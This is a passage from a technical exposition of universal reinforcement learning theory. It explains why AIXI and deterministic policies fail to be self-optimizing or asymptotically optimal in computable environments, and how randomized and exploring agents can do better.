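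### No policy is self-optimizing for everything computable

No policy, Bayesian or not, is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments, so the theorem's condition fails for that class.

For average reward over a lifetime, the two HeavenHell environments are enough to prove this. In the discounted version, a fatal first step does not count against the agent, so the proof needs a trap that the agent can still fall into later. Let the left lever give reward 1/2 every time. In environment $A$, the first pull of the right lever leads to reward 1 forever, and in environment $B$ it leads to reward 0 forever. Suppose the agent has pulled only the left lever so far, and consider any policy from this point on. Let $q$ be the expected share of the remaining discounted weight that falls on or after the first pull of the right lever. The two environments look the same until that pull,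 so $q$ is the same in both.

| | Best possible value | Value of the policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment $A$ | 1 | $(1+q)/2$ | $(1-q)/2$ |
| Environment $B$ | 1/2 | $(1-q)/2$ | $q/2$ |

The two gaps add up to 1/2 for every policy, at every step and under every discount function, so they cannot both go to zero. Therefore no sequence of policies satisfies the condition after a history of left pulls. In the corridor, a patient agent could make the reward lost to an experiment negligible, but the loss from a trap lasts for the whole future, however long the horizon.

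In *Roger the robot*, an online introduction to AIXI and its relatives, Aslanides describes traps as central to many of the negative results about general environments. The obvious way to seek a positive result is to look for classes of environments without traps.

### Classes that admit self-optimizing policies

Many standard problems in AI are ergodic Markov decision processes or can be redescribed as such. A *bandit*, a slot machine with several levers whose odds never change, is an ergodic process with a single state. Hutter remarked that, as far as he knew, his result for growing horizons was new even for bandits.

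Legg, working with Hutter, arranged such problems in a taxonomy. In a classification task, the agent sees cases such as lists of medical measurements. Sometimes it sees the correct label, and sometimes it has to supply the label and earns a reward if it is right. Its answers do not affect which case comes next, so a wrong answer cannot prevent it from earning rewards later.

Legg turns a series of games into a bandit by treating each game as one large action. If that action is a list of moves, the agent must commit to all of them before seeing its opponent's replies, so the reduction works better if the action is a complete strategy for one game. There are finitely many such strategies, and each is one lever of the bandit. Even simple games have a huge number of strategies, so the agent may take extremely long to find the best one.

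In other processes, the next percept depends on the last $n$ steps. One can turn these into ordinary Markov decision processes by treating those $n$ steps as the state. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) uses this to prove that Bayes-optimal policies for a mixture of such processes are self-optimizing, if the processes are ergodic and their probabilities do not change over time. The result supports the claim that a real program, which approximates AIXI by mixing over environments of this type, is self-optimizing in that class. The program has this guarantee, which AIXI lacks for its own class, because its class of environments is much narrower.

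| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ergodic Markov decision processes | Some policy visits every state infinitely often |
| Bandits | The odds of each lever never change |
| Classification tasks | New cases do not depend on earlier cases or answers |
| Repeated games | Each game has a fixed length and starts afresh |
| Processes with a memory of $n$ steps | Ergodic when the last $n$ steps count as the state |
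| Sequence prediction | The sequence's probabilities are computable |

The result for the last class does not rely on ergodicity. A computable sequence need never return to an earlier state, but a wrong prediction loses only the reward for that step.

### Environments that forgive quickly enough

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) looked for what these classes have in common. They argued that an agent only needs to be able to get back to the same level of reward, not to the same state. They had published a first version of their answer in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*.

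Suppose two agents act in the same environment. One acts optimally from the start, while the other takes $k$ arbitrary steps and only then learns what the environment is. The environment is *value-stable* if the second agent can keep up with the first from then on, apart from a total loss that grows more slowly than $k$ and an arbitrarily small loss per step. The probability of failing to keep up must also shrink quickly, at a rate that does not depend on the history.

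Ryabko and Hutter proved that any countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, as measured by average reward over an infinite lifetime. An agent following their policy assumes that one environment in the class is the true one and acts on that working hypothesis until its average reward is close to what that environment allows. It then acts as if it were in another environment that would allow a higher average reward. If the higher reward does not come, the agent eventually drops that candidate and returns to its working hypothesis. Each attempt has little effect on the long-run average, because an agent in a value-stable environment can catch up afterward.

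Ergodic processes with finitely many states are value-stable, since the time needed to return to a good state does not depend on the number $k of bad steps taken before. Prediction tasks are value-stable too, because an agent that learns the truth can start giving correct answers at the next step. So are some environments that cannot be described with finitely many states. Ryabko and Hutter give the example of an endless row of slot machines, where the agent can play the current machine, move one machine up the row, or go straight back to the first one. After $k$ bad steps, the agent needs only about $\sqrt{k}$ steps to catch up, because a good policy can move up the row slowly and still do well.

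If the agent can only go back one machine at a time, the environment may no longer be value-stable. For example, when only the first machine pays, an agent that has moved $k$ machines up the row needs $k$ steps to return. It can still recover completely, but the loss grows in proportion to $k$.

This difference matters because Ryabko and Hutter also constructed a class without traps that no single policy can learn. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, button $a$ always gives a reward of 1/2, and button $b$ gives 0 at first. In environment $s$, for $s = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, button $b$ begins to give 1 once the agent has pressed $a$ at least $s$ times and has pressed $b$ more times in a row than it has pressed $a$ in total. In environment 0, $b$ always gives 0.

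After 1,000 presses of $a$, an agent has to press $b$ 1,001 times in a row to find out whether $b$ will give reward. In environment 0, this cuts its average reward so far from 0.5 to about 0.25. A single test is not enough, because $s$ may be larger than 1,000. If the agent ever stops testing, it fails in some environment with a larger $s$. If it tests forever, its average in environment 0 keeps falling back to 0.25 or less. An agent with a known, long lifetime could avoid the problem by testing once, early on, but an agent that lives forever cannot.

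If we remove environment 0, the class becomes learnable, even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable. The agent can then safely keep trying $b$, because it is certain to yield reward eventually. Value-stability is therefore sufficient for learnability but not necessary, and adding a single environment can make a learnable class unlearnable. Environment 0 and the others are all computable, so AIXI's class contains them as well as the traps.

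## Asymptotic optimality: why AIXI does not have it

No policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments, so AIXI's failure to be self-optimizing there is no reason to prefer another agent. Hutter knew in 2003 that this result applied to every universal model, including AIXI. Asymptotic optimality is an easier requirement, which concerns a policy's performance only along the histories that the policy itself produces. Some agents meet it in the same class and AIXI does not, so this failure does count against AIXI.

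In the earlier two-lever example with a trap, no policy does well in both environments after a long run of left pulls. But a policy that pulls the right lever at step 1 is asymptotically optimal in both, because from step 2 it is in heaven or in hell, where no other policy would do better. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) concede in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent counts as optimal even if its own choices led it into a hell it cannot leave.

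### Four kinds of convergence

Let a policy $\pi$ act in the true environment $\mu$ from the first step, and call

$$g_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

its gap at step $t$. The gap depends on the history, and so on chance. The policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if the gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, but random quantities can go to zero in several ways.

| Form | Condition for every $\mu$ in the class |
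|---|---|
| Strong | $g_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[g_t] \to 0$ |
| In probability | $P^{\pi}_{\mu}(g_t > \varepsilon) \to 0$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} g_k \to 0$ with probability 1 |

The strong form implies the other three. The forms in mean and in probability are equivalent because the gap is always between 0 and 1. If the expected gap is 0.0001, the gap exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 1%. Conversely, if the gap exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 1%, the expected gap is at most 0.02.

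Neither the weak form nor the form in mean implies the other. To see this, suppose the gap is always either 1/2 or 0. This is roughly the case for an agent that gives almost all weight to its next reward and sometimes reacts badly to a random signal it has just observed.

| When the gap is 1/2 | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| At step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently | No | Yes | Yes |
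| Throughout steps $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}-1$ with probability $1/n$, independently for each $n \ge 1$ | No | Yes | No |

In the first row, the agent is certain to make a serious mistake at every step that is a power of two, which gives 20 mistakes in its first million steps. The mistakes never end, but their share of all steps goes to zero. In the last row, a mistake at any particular late step is unlikely, but whole blocks of mistakes keep occurring because the probabilities $1/n$ add up to infinity. Each bad block is one step longer than all the steps before it combined, so the average gap keeps returning to at least 1/4.

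Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak forms. They admit that the weak one is somewhat arbitrary, since a stricter version could require the number of serious mistakes to stay below the logarithm of the agent's age. They chose the weakest version they thought still made sense. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference with a slot machine whose levers pay with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Under geometric discounting, the strong form requires the probability of pulling the better lever to approach 1, while the weak form requires only that the better lever's share of all pulls approach 1.

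None of these conditions limits how long the agent may take to approach optimal behavior. Asymptotic optimality in probability resembles the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, but those usually also limit how long the learner may take. No such limit is possible for the class of all computable environments.

### The conjecture and its refutation

According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter's 2005 book conjectured that AIXI has the weak form in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes it as a conjecture about the strong form. Hutter is an author of both papers, but the 2011 paper with Lattimore is closer in time to the book and was the first to distinguish the two forms. The conjecture is false on either account, because Orseau refuted the weak form and the strong form implies it.

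Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI, as Hutter then defined it, can be suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any *static* prior. A static prior is one that the designer fixes before the first step and that only Bayes' rule changes afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter summarise the result as showing that no Bayesian agent with a static prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, even if the class is restricted to deterministic ones.

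Orseau's second paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), further assumes that a program can calculate how far ahead the agent looks. This is a mild condition that all the usual discount functions satisfy. The proof needs this assumption because its environment adjusts to the agent's horizon.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, since researchers normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration against exploitation in a principled way.

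### An agent that gives up too early

Cohen and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate. The left lever always gives 1/2. The right lever gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it never pays. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the right lever never pays and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps 0, 1, 2, ..., with weights 1/4, 1/12, 1/24, .... Discounting is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$.

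At step 0, trying the right lever is worthwhile. It succeeds with probability 1/4, and after a failure the agent can go back to the left lever, having lost one reward. Trying the right lever therefore has an expected value of at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pulling left.

Now suppose the agent tries the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the lever never pays rises to 102/103. Even if another test were certain to succeed in all the remaining cases, it would be worth at most

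$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455 .$$

The agent therefore stays with the left lever. It learns nothing about the right lever by pulling the left one, so its calculation never changes. If the right lever starts giving reward at step 150, the agent misses half the available reward at every step from then on.

The agent usually stops testing the lever long before step 100. After a failed test at step 9, the probability that the lever never yields a reward is 11/12, and a further test is worth at most 0.496. So the agent makes at most one failed test after step 8.

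This example depends on its prior, and other priors can keep an agent testing forever. For instance, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI expect eternal punishment unless it pulls the right lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each failed test forfeits only one reward, so the value of obeying stays at about 0.45 or more, and AIXI never has a reason to disobey. A proof that covers every prior needs an environment where testing loses so much reward that even an agent with this belief stops.

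### The proof for every prior

Leike's thesis contains a short version of Orseau's proof. It uses a deterministic environment $\mu$ with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. Pulling the right lever at step $t$ starts a period in which the agent gets no reward whatever it does. The period lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discounted weight is left, and then the agent returns to the levers. The following table shows how long the period lasts under two discount functions.

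| Right lever pulled at step | Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Weights $1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 459 steps | about 10,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 917 steps | about 100 million steps |
| 1,000,000 | 1,375 steps | about a trillion steps |

Unlike the earlier corridor of 459 steps, this stretch grows along with the horizon, so patience does not help.

The best policy in $\mu$ is to pull the left lever forever, which has value 1/2. The proof first shows that a Bayes-optimal agent in $\mu$ eventually stops pulling the right lever.

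1. Suppose instead that the agent pulls it infinitely often. Whenever it is about to do so at step $t$, its true value is at most $1/t$, because almost all the weight falls on the barren stretch.
2. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's estimate of its own value approaches the true value. At the steps where it pulls the right lever, its estimate must therefore go to zero.
3. But the estimate cannot go to zero. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and gives every observed percept probability 1, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w_\mu$. Always pulling left has value 1/2 in $\mu$ and at least 0 in every other environment, so its value in the mixture is at least $w_\mu/2$. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well:

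$$V^{\pi_\xi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; w_\mu(h_{<t})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{w_\mu}{2}.$$

These two statements contradict each other, so the agent pulls the right lever only finitely often. Let $t_0$ be a step by which the agent has made its last such pull and returned from the barren stretch.

The final part of the proof constructs a second environment, $\nu$, which is identical to $\mu$ before step $t_0$. From then on, the right lever in $\nu$ gives a reward of 1 at every pull. The agent could discover the change only by pulling that lever. Until it does, it sees exactly what it would see in $\mu$, so it acts exactly as it would in $\mu$ and never pulls the lever again. It gets 1/2 at every step while 1 is available, and so

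$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_\xi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{for every } t \ge t_0 .$$

All four forms of asymptotic optimality fail here. The gap does not shrink, its expected value is 1/2, and so is its long-run average.

The environment $\nu$ is computable because its program consists of the program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$. As with the buddy environments, this program exists even if nobody can calculate $t_0$.

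The third step of the proof makes the result independent of the prior. Even an agent that is almost certain staying with the left lever leads to hell gives $\mu$ some weight, and in $\mu$ the left lever is safe. Staying is therefore always worth at least $w_\mu/2$, while the true value of testing falls below any positive number.

### No stopping date

Suppose the prior weight of $\mu$ is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The agent's estimate of its own value then never falls below $2^{-21}$. The true value of pulling the right lever at step $t$ is at most $1/t$, so it is below $2^{-21}$ after about 2.1 million steps.

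The agent may not have stopped by then, because it acts on its estimate rather than the true value and may still expect a reward that never comes. On-policy value convergence guarantees that such errors eventually become too small to matter, but not by any particular step, so the proof gives no upper bound on $t_0$.

The argument does limit how often the agent can make this mistake. After step $2^{22}$ (about 4.2 million), the true value of a visit to the right lever is at most $2^{-22}$. If the agent goes anyway, it estimates the value at $2^{-21}$ or more, so it must assign a probability of at least $2^{-22}$ to finding some reward during the barren stretch. When it finds none, the probability that the mixture assigns to the whole history falls by at least that proportion. This probability cannot fall below the prior weight of $\mu$, so the agent can make at most about 58 million such visits.

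The last of them may come extremely late. A short program can specify an enormous step number at which the right lever starts to give reward, and an agent that gives this possibility enough weight may wait until that step to try the lever.

However, the threshold of $2^{-21}$ is very conservative, because it counts only the reward from the left lever in $\mu$. The left lever also keeps giving reward in many other environments consistent with the same history. An agent that takes them into account will usually assign a value close to 1/2 to staying with the left lever, and will give up on the right lever far sooner.

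### The "good enough" effect

Orseau called this behaviour the *good enough* effect. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that a Bayesian agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected payoff does not justify further exploration. People do the same when they try a restaurant twice, dislike it and never return, so they do not find out if it later hires a better cook.

The effect is compatible with Bayes optimality. In $\nu$, the agent never rules out the true environment, because $\nu$ is deterministic and its weight, like that of $\mu$, never falls below its initial level. But the agent also considers it possible that the right lever will start giving reward a thousand steps later, or never, and a test at the wrong time leads to another stretch without reward. If it is 90% sure that a test will bring almost nothing, the test is worth at most about 0.1, compared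 with 1/2 for staying. Only someone who already knows about the change at $t_0$ can say that the agent should try again.

A policy that tests the right lever often enough to succeed in $\nu$ loses reward on those tests in $\mu$ and in every similar environment. Under AIXI's prior, the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain, since no policy has a higher value in the mixture than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues therefore state that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment.

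In the 2013 paper, Orseau describes AIXI's suboptimal behaviour as "still the most rational one" and concludes that universal reinforcement learning is difficult. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* also treats AIXI's failure as a sign that reinforcement learning is intrinsically difficult. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is not worth taking.

This defence of the agent's rationality is convincing, but it does not rescue Hutter's conjecture, which was about how much reward AIXI gets in the true environment. In $\nu$, AIXI gets half of the available reward forever, even though it could fix this at any time by pulling the right lever once.

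Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that discounts the future must start collecting rewards early, when it still knows little and relies on its prior. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, a failed test loses the agent a tenth of the value of staying, however old the agent is. Each failure also makes success seem less likely to the agent, so at some point the expected gain from another test is too small to justify the loss.

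*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) attributes the failure to environments where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids such actions, so it explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior. The risk of permanent loss is one way for exploration to stop, but the proof does not need it. Every barren stretch in $\mu$ ends, and it only has to last for nearly all of the future the agent cares about when it chooses.

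Lattimore and Hutter compare Orseau's theorem with 1986 results in Bayesian statistics showing that a Bayesian who only observes data can fail to converge to the truth. They note that the details are very different. AIXI correctly predicts what it observes in $\nu$ and is wrong only about the lever it no longer pulls.

### Why a better prior does not help

The theorem holds for every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight. It therefore covers every reference machine, including any that researchers might later agree is natural.

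Changing the prior does not solve the problem, because the proof constructs $\nu$ after the prior is fixed. Suppose a designer learns of $\nu$ and raises its weight until AIXI pulls the right lever at step $t_0$. The new agent succeeds in $\nu$. In $\mu$, it pulls the lever at $t_0$, finds nothing, and eventually makes a last visit at some later step. It therefore fails in an environment where the lever starts giving reward only after that visit. The designer can change the prior again, but each new agent also makes a last visit in $\mu$, so the proof can construct another environment in which it fails.

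Giving $\mu$ more weight does not help either. With a prior weight of 1/2 instead of $2^{-20}$, the agent's estimate can never fall below 1/4, so the agent has even less reason to keep testing.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead attributes AIXI's failure to bad universal priors such as the dogmatic one, citing Orseau's papers along with Leike and Hutter's. Bad priors can cause the failure, but Orseau proved much more than that. This account could easily mislead a reader into thinking that a good universal prior would solve the problem.

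Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make AIXI do badly in nearly every environment, though a sensible choice of universal Turing machine may well prevent this. Orseau's theorem implies that AIXI fails in at least some environments under every universal prior.

How much this matters depends partly on how likely those environments are. The theorem does not imply that AIXI fails often, and in $\mu$ itself AIXI acts optimally from $t_0$ onwards. Under the standard universal prior, the weight of $\nu$ depends on how many bits it takes to specify $t_0$. For a typical number around one million, this is 20 bits or slightly more, so $\nu$ has roughly a millionth of the weight of $\mu$. AIXI therefore assigns a very low probability to a change at exactly that step. But the change can come at any step after the last visit, so there are infinitely many environments like $\nu$. They are not exotic,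 since they need only contain an option that improves after the agent has given up on it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding a better exploration component to AIXI. This remedy is sound, although the paper's explanation of why AIXI fails is incomplete. The added component changes how the agent chooses its actions and leaves the prior alone. The resulting agent explores even when it expects less reward from doing so, and is therefore no longer Bayes-optimal.

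## Limits that no deterministic agent can pass

An agent that explores more than AIXI can do better, but in 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved three limits that apply to every *deterministic* policy, meaning one in which the history fully determines the next action.

1. No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable.
2. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
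3. Under the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether it is computable or not.

The strong form requires the gap in value to shrink to zero, while the weak form requires only that the gap's average over time does. All three results concern the class of all deterministic computable environments. They also hold for larger classes such as AIXI's, because a policy has to succeed in every environment of its class, including these.

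### Exploration has to stop, and must not stop

In the first proof, the agent has two actions, up and down. In environment $\mu$, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. Suppose that some deterministic policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal, and call a series of downs a *long run* if it uses up a quarter of the remaining discounted weight. At the start of a long run, the value of $\pi$ in $\mu$ is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is 1/8 below the optimum. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to go to zero, so there is a step $T$ after which $\pi$ never starts another long run.

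The second environment, $\nu$, is identical to $\mu$ except that, from step $T$ on, the press that completes a long run of downs gives a reward of 1, and so does every later press of down. Since $\pi$ starts no long runs after $T$, it gets the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and acts the same way. Its value is at most 1/2. Always pressing down has a value of at least 3/4, because at most a quarter of the weight falls on the steps before the rewards begin. The gap is therefore at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ onwards.

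Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, a long run takes 29 presses. Making such a run in $\mu$ lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.37. In $\nu$, the same 29 presses are worth about 0.75 if the agent keeps pressing afterward.

The long runs matter for agents whose horizon grows. Geometric discounting does not really need them, because a single press of down lowers the agent's value by 0.005 at any age, so a strongly optimal policy would have to stop pressing down in $\mu$ altogether. With weights $1/k^2$, one press at step $t$ lowers the value by only about $1/(2t)$, so $\pi$ could keep making single tests forever while its gap from the optimal value went to zero. A long run takes about $t/3$ presses, or 333,000 at step one million, and always lowers the value by at least 1/8.

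The discount function has to be computable because the program for $\nu$ must compute how long a run needs to be. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but expect those functions to be pathological.

When a deterministic policy acts in a deterministic environment, nothing is random, so the strong form, the form in mean and the form in probability all require the same thing, that the gap goes to zero. The first result therefore rules out all three.

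In Orseau's proof, AIXI stops testing because its prior gives another test too low an expected value. Here, $\pi$ has to stop because testing is a mistake in $\mu$, and a strongly optimal policy cannot keep making mistakes of a fixed size. This proof assumes nothing about how $\pi$ chooses its actions, so it still applies if $\pi$ has a better prior or a better rule for exploring.

### An environment that runs the agent's program

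The weak form allows infinitely many mistakes if they become rare enough, but no computable deterministic policy achieves even that. The proof uses an environment that contains a copy of the policy's program. At each step, the environment runs the copy on the history so far to compute the policy's next action. It gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other one. The policy never gets any reward, while the best policy gets 1 at every step, so the gap between them is 1 under any discount function.

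Learning does not help, because the copy learns the same things. Suppose a policy repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure. If it starts with up, it fails, switches to down, fails again, and alternates forever. The rewarded actions are down, up, down, up and so on, a pattern most people would notice within a few steps. A program that checks for alternation would succeed here, but it would fail in its own hostile environment, which follows a pattern it does not find.

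This environment has to calculate the policy's action at every step, whereas a buddy environment only has to store one action. This environment is therefore computable only if the policy is. AIXI's policy is not computable, so this argument does not apply to it.

That is little help to anyone who wants to build an agent, since we can only build computable ones. Lattimore and Hutter give several replies to this problem. One is to let the agent use random numbers, which they call a good solution if true randomness exists. But elsewhere in the same paper they list it as an open question whether a computable agent with random numbers can be weakly optimal, and say they think it unlikely.

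A small change to their proof supports the pessimistic view. If a program can calculate how likely the agent is to take each action, an environment can reward whichever action is less likely. The agent's expected reward is then at most 1/2, up to rounding error in the calculation, while the best policy still gets 1. An ordinary program with a random number generator therefore fails as well.

Lattimore and Hutter's reply about complexity is more convincing. The hostile environment is roughly as complex as the agent it defeats, so the agent is unlikely to meet it unless the world is adversarial. If the agent's program is a million bits long, the environment has a weight of very roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ under the standard universal prior.

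But complexity here means program length, not running time. A capable learner might have a short program that needs an enormous amount of computation, and its hostile environment would then have a short program too. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that the environment may itself be a learning agent, and the two could then enter an arms race of increasing complexity.

They suggest that a computable agent might still be optimal in a very large class that excludes its hostile environment. Their weakly optimal policy can run on a computer with a random number generator if a program can list all the environments in the class. No program can list all computable environments, but one can list all finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. This class is much narrower than AIXI's but still contains a great many problems.

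In their remaining replies, Lattimore and Hutter suggest lowering the standard. In practice, they say, people care about what an agent does long before the limit, and even weak optimality may be too much to require. They would welcome a weaker notion that is still useful, but they do not propose one.

### When a test takes half a lifetime

If the agent doesn't have to be computable, a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal under geometric discounting. The agent must keep testing its other options, but it can do so rarely enough that the tests take up a share of its time that shrinks to zero. This works only if the tests are short compared with the agent's age.

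The table shows how long a test must last to use up half of the remaining discounted weight. Each percentage is the test's share of the agent's life up to the end of the test. The weights in the middle column have a horizon that grows, but more slowly than time. They are an example from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016).

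| Test starts at step | Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | Weights $1/(k(k+1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 steps (6%) | 44 steps (4%) | 1,000 steps (50%) |
| 1,000,000 | 69 steps (0.007%) | about 1,400 steps (0.1%) | 1,000,000 steps (50%) |

In the last column, a test always takes as many steps as the agent has already taken. Lattimore and Hutter's third proof derives a contradiction from this. In environment $\mu$, pressing up now gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing down gives 1/4. Suppose $\pi$ is weakly optimal and presses down from step $t$ to step $2t$.

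At each step in the first half of this run, the presses still to come carry at least a quarter of the remaining weight, and each gives 1/4 less than up would, so the gap is at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. These steps make up a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so the average gap over the first $2t$ steps is at least 1/64. If $\pi$ made infinitely many such runs, the average would be at least 1/64 infinitely often and could not go to zero. So $\pi$ makes only finitely many such runs.

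As before, pressing down in $\nu$ earns a reward of 1 only after another such run, made later than the last one that $\pi$ makes. Always pressing down in $\nu$ earns 1/4 for about half the weight and 1 for the rest, a value of about 5/8, while the value of $\pi$ is at most 1/2. The gap stays at about 1/8 or more, and so does its long-run average.

Lattimore and Hutter expected a similar result for other horizons that grow in proportion to time, but warned that the proof would probably be messy. Lattimore proved a general version in 2013. It rules out weakly optimal deterministic policies whenever, for some fixed tolerance, the effective horizon is infinitely often at least some fixed positive fraction of the agent's age. The result covers all weights $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, including $1/k^2$.

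A growing horizon can therefore also be a drawback, although the Bayes-optimal policy needed one in ergodic processes. The weights $1/k^2$ worked well in those processes, but their horizon grows too fast for weak optimality in all computable environments. The weights in the middle column satisfy both requirements.

Lattimore and Hutter also considered replacing the discount function with Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on the total reward. All the negative results still hold under this change, but the positive result for geometric discounting does not.

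### What an agent has to explore

The first and third proofs both assume that the policy succeeds in $\mu$ and deduce that it must eventually stop making a certain kind of test there. They then construct $\nu$, which differs from $\mu$ only in what such a test would reveal. The policy cannot tell the two environments apart, so the behaviour that succeeds in $\mu$ makes it fail in $\nu$. Lattimore and Hutter describe all their negative proofs this way, although the one about computable policies needs only one environment.

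To avoid this kind of failure, an agent must never stop testing for good. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues) states the general requirement that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore "infinitely often for the duration of an effective horizon".

An agent that keeps testing forever can still fail if each test is too short. Suppose that up always gives 0.05, and that down gives nothing until the agent has pressed it 200 times in a row, after which it gives 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always pressing down has a value of $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, well over twice the value of always pressing up. An agent that never presses down more than 100 times in a row never finds the larger reward, even if it repeats the test infinitely often.

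At a tolerance of 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 presses, so tests of that length are long enough to find any reward that affects the agent's value by more than 0.01. But asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to eventually fall below every positive number. The longest tests therefore have to keep getting longer, even for an agent whose horizon at any fixed tolerance never changes.

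### "No agent" or no deterministic agent?

In the abstract of their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter say that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. But they define a policy as a function from histories to actions, which excludes policies that choose at random. They note that their second result does not rule out random policies, but do not say this about the first.

Leike and Hutter repeated the broader claim in 2015. In a table of optimality notions, they listed the strong form as "impossible" and concluded that the weak form was the only nontrivial notion still possible. They too had defined policies as deterministic, so the entry was correct under that definition, but a reader could easily take it to cover all agents.

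A year later, Leike and colleagues, including Lattimore and Hutter, clarified that the strong form had been proved impossible only for deterministic policies and that the question was open for random ones. Leike also stressed that the result on fast-growing horizons has the same restriction. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues settled the question for bounded horizons by constructing Inq, a random policy that is strongly optimal.

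Randomness makes such a difference because the value of a policy is an expectation, which for a random policy averages over the policy's own future choices. The value of a deterministic policy that is about to press down in $\mu$ already includes the full loss, whereas the value of a random policy that presses down with a small probability includes only that fraction of the loss.

Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. At step one million, the probability that it explores at all in the next 459 steps is about 0.05%, so its value in $\mu$ is almost exactly 1/2, and it approaches 1/2 as the agent gets older. Yet the probabilities $1/t$ add up to infinity. The expected number of explorations is about 14 in the first million steps and 28 in the first trillion, and with probability 1 the agent explores infinitely often. The proof requires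 a step $T$ after which it would be safe to hide the reward, and for this agent no such step exists.

Longer tests are harder to fit in. If the agent decides independently at each step and presses down with probability $1/t$, the expected number of times it presses down twice in a row is only 1 over its infinite lifetime. If it instead committed to a whole run of 29 presses whenever it started one, the other 28 would be certain after the first press, and its value would drop by more than 0.1. With infinitely many runs, this would happen infinitely often, so the agent would not be strongly optimal.

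The agent therefore has to decide again at each step whether to continue, and still complete infinitely many runs. For runs of 29, it can do this by pressing down with probability $t^{-1/29}$ at step $t$. The probability of 29 presses in a row is then about $1/t$, which is large enough to produce infinitely many runs, while the probability of a single press still goes to zero. The agent learns very slowly this way. At step one million, it still presses down 62% of the time, and this share does not fall to 1% until step $10^{58}$.

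The random agent also keeps making the mistakes that prevent a deterministic agent from being strongly optimal. In $\mu$, it makes infinitely many runs of 29 unrewarded presses. Fixing all its coin tosses in advance would turn it into a deterministic policy with a gap of at least 1/8 at the start of every run. It counts as strongly optimal in $\mu$ only because no one can predict the next run from the history alone. For a random policy, strong optimality means that serious mistakes become ever less likely, but they may never stop.

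Randomness helps less when the horizon grows in proportion to time, as it does with weights $1/(k(k+1))$. An agent could then make its half-lifetime tests less and less likely without ever stopping them, like the earlier agent whose mistakes came in longer and longer blocks. In the environment $\mu$ where down gives 1/4, such an agent can be optimal in mean, but its average gap keeps returning to at least 1/64, so it is not weakly optimal.

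## Agents that are asymptotically optimal, and how they differ from AIXI

AIXI fails in some computable environments because it eventually stops exploring. Several other agents either keep exploring or explore enough before they stop, and each is asymptotically optimal in some sense.

In both the generous and stingy environments from earlier, the left lever gives 0.5. The right lever gives 1 in the generous environment and 0 in the stingy one. If the prior weight on the generous environment is 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the right lever, but an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try it.

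### Exploring in bursts

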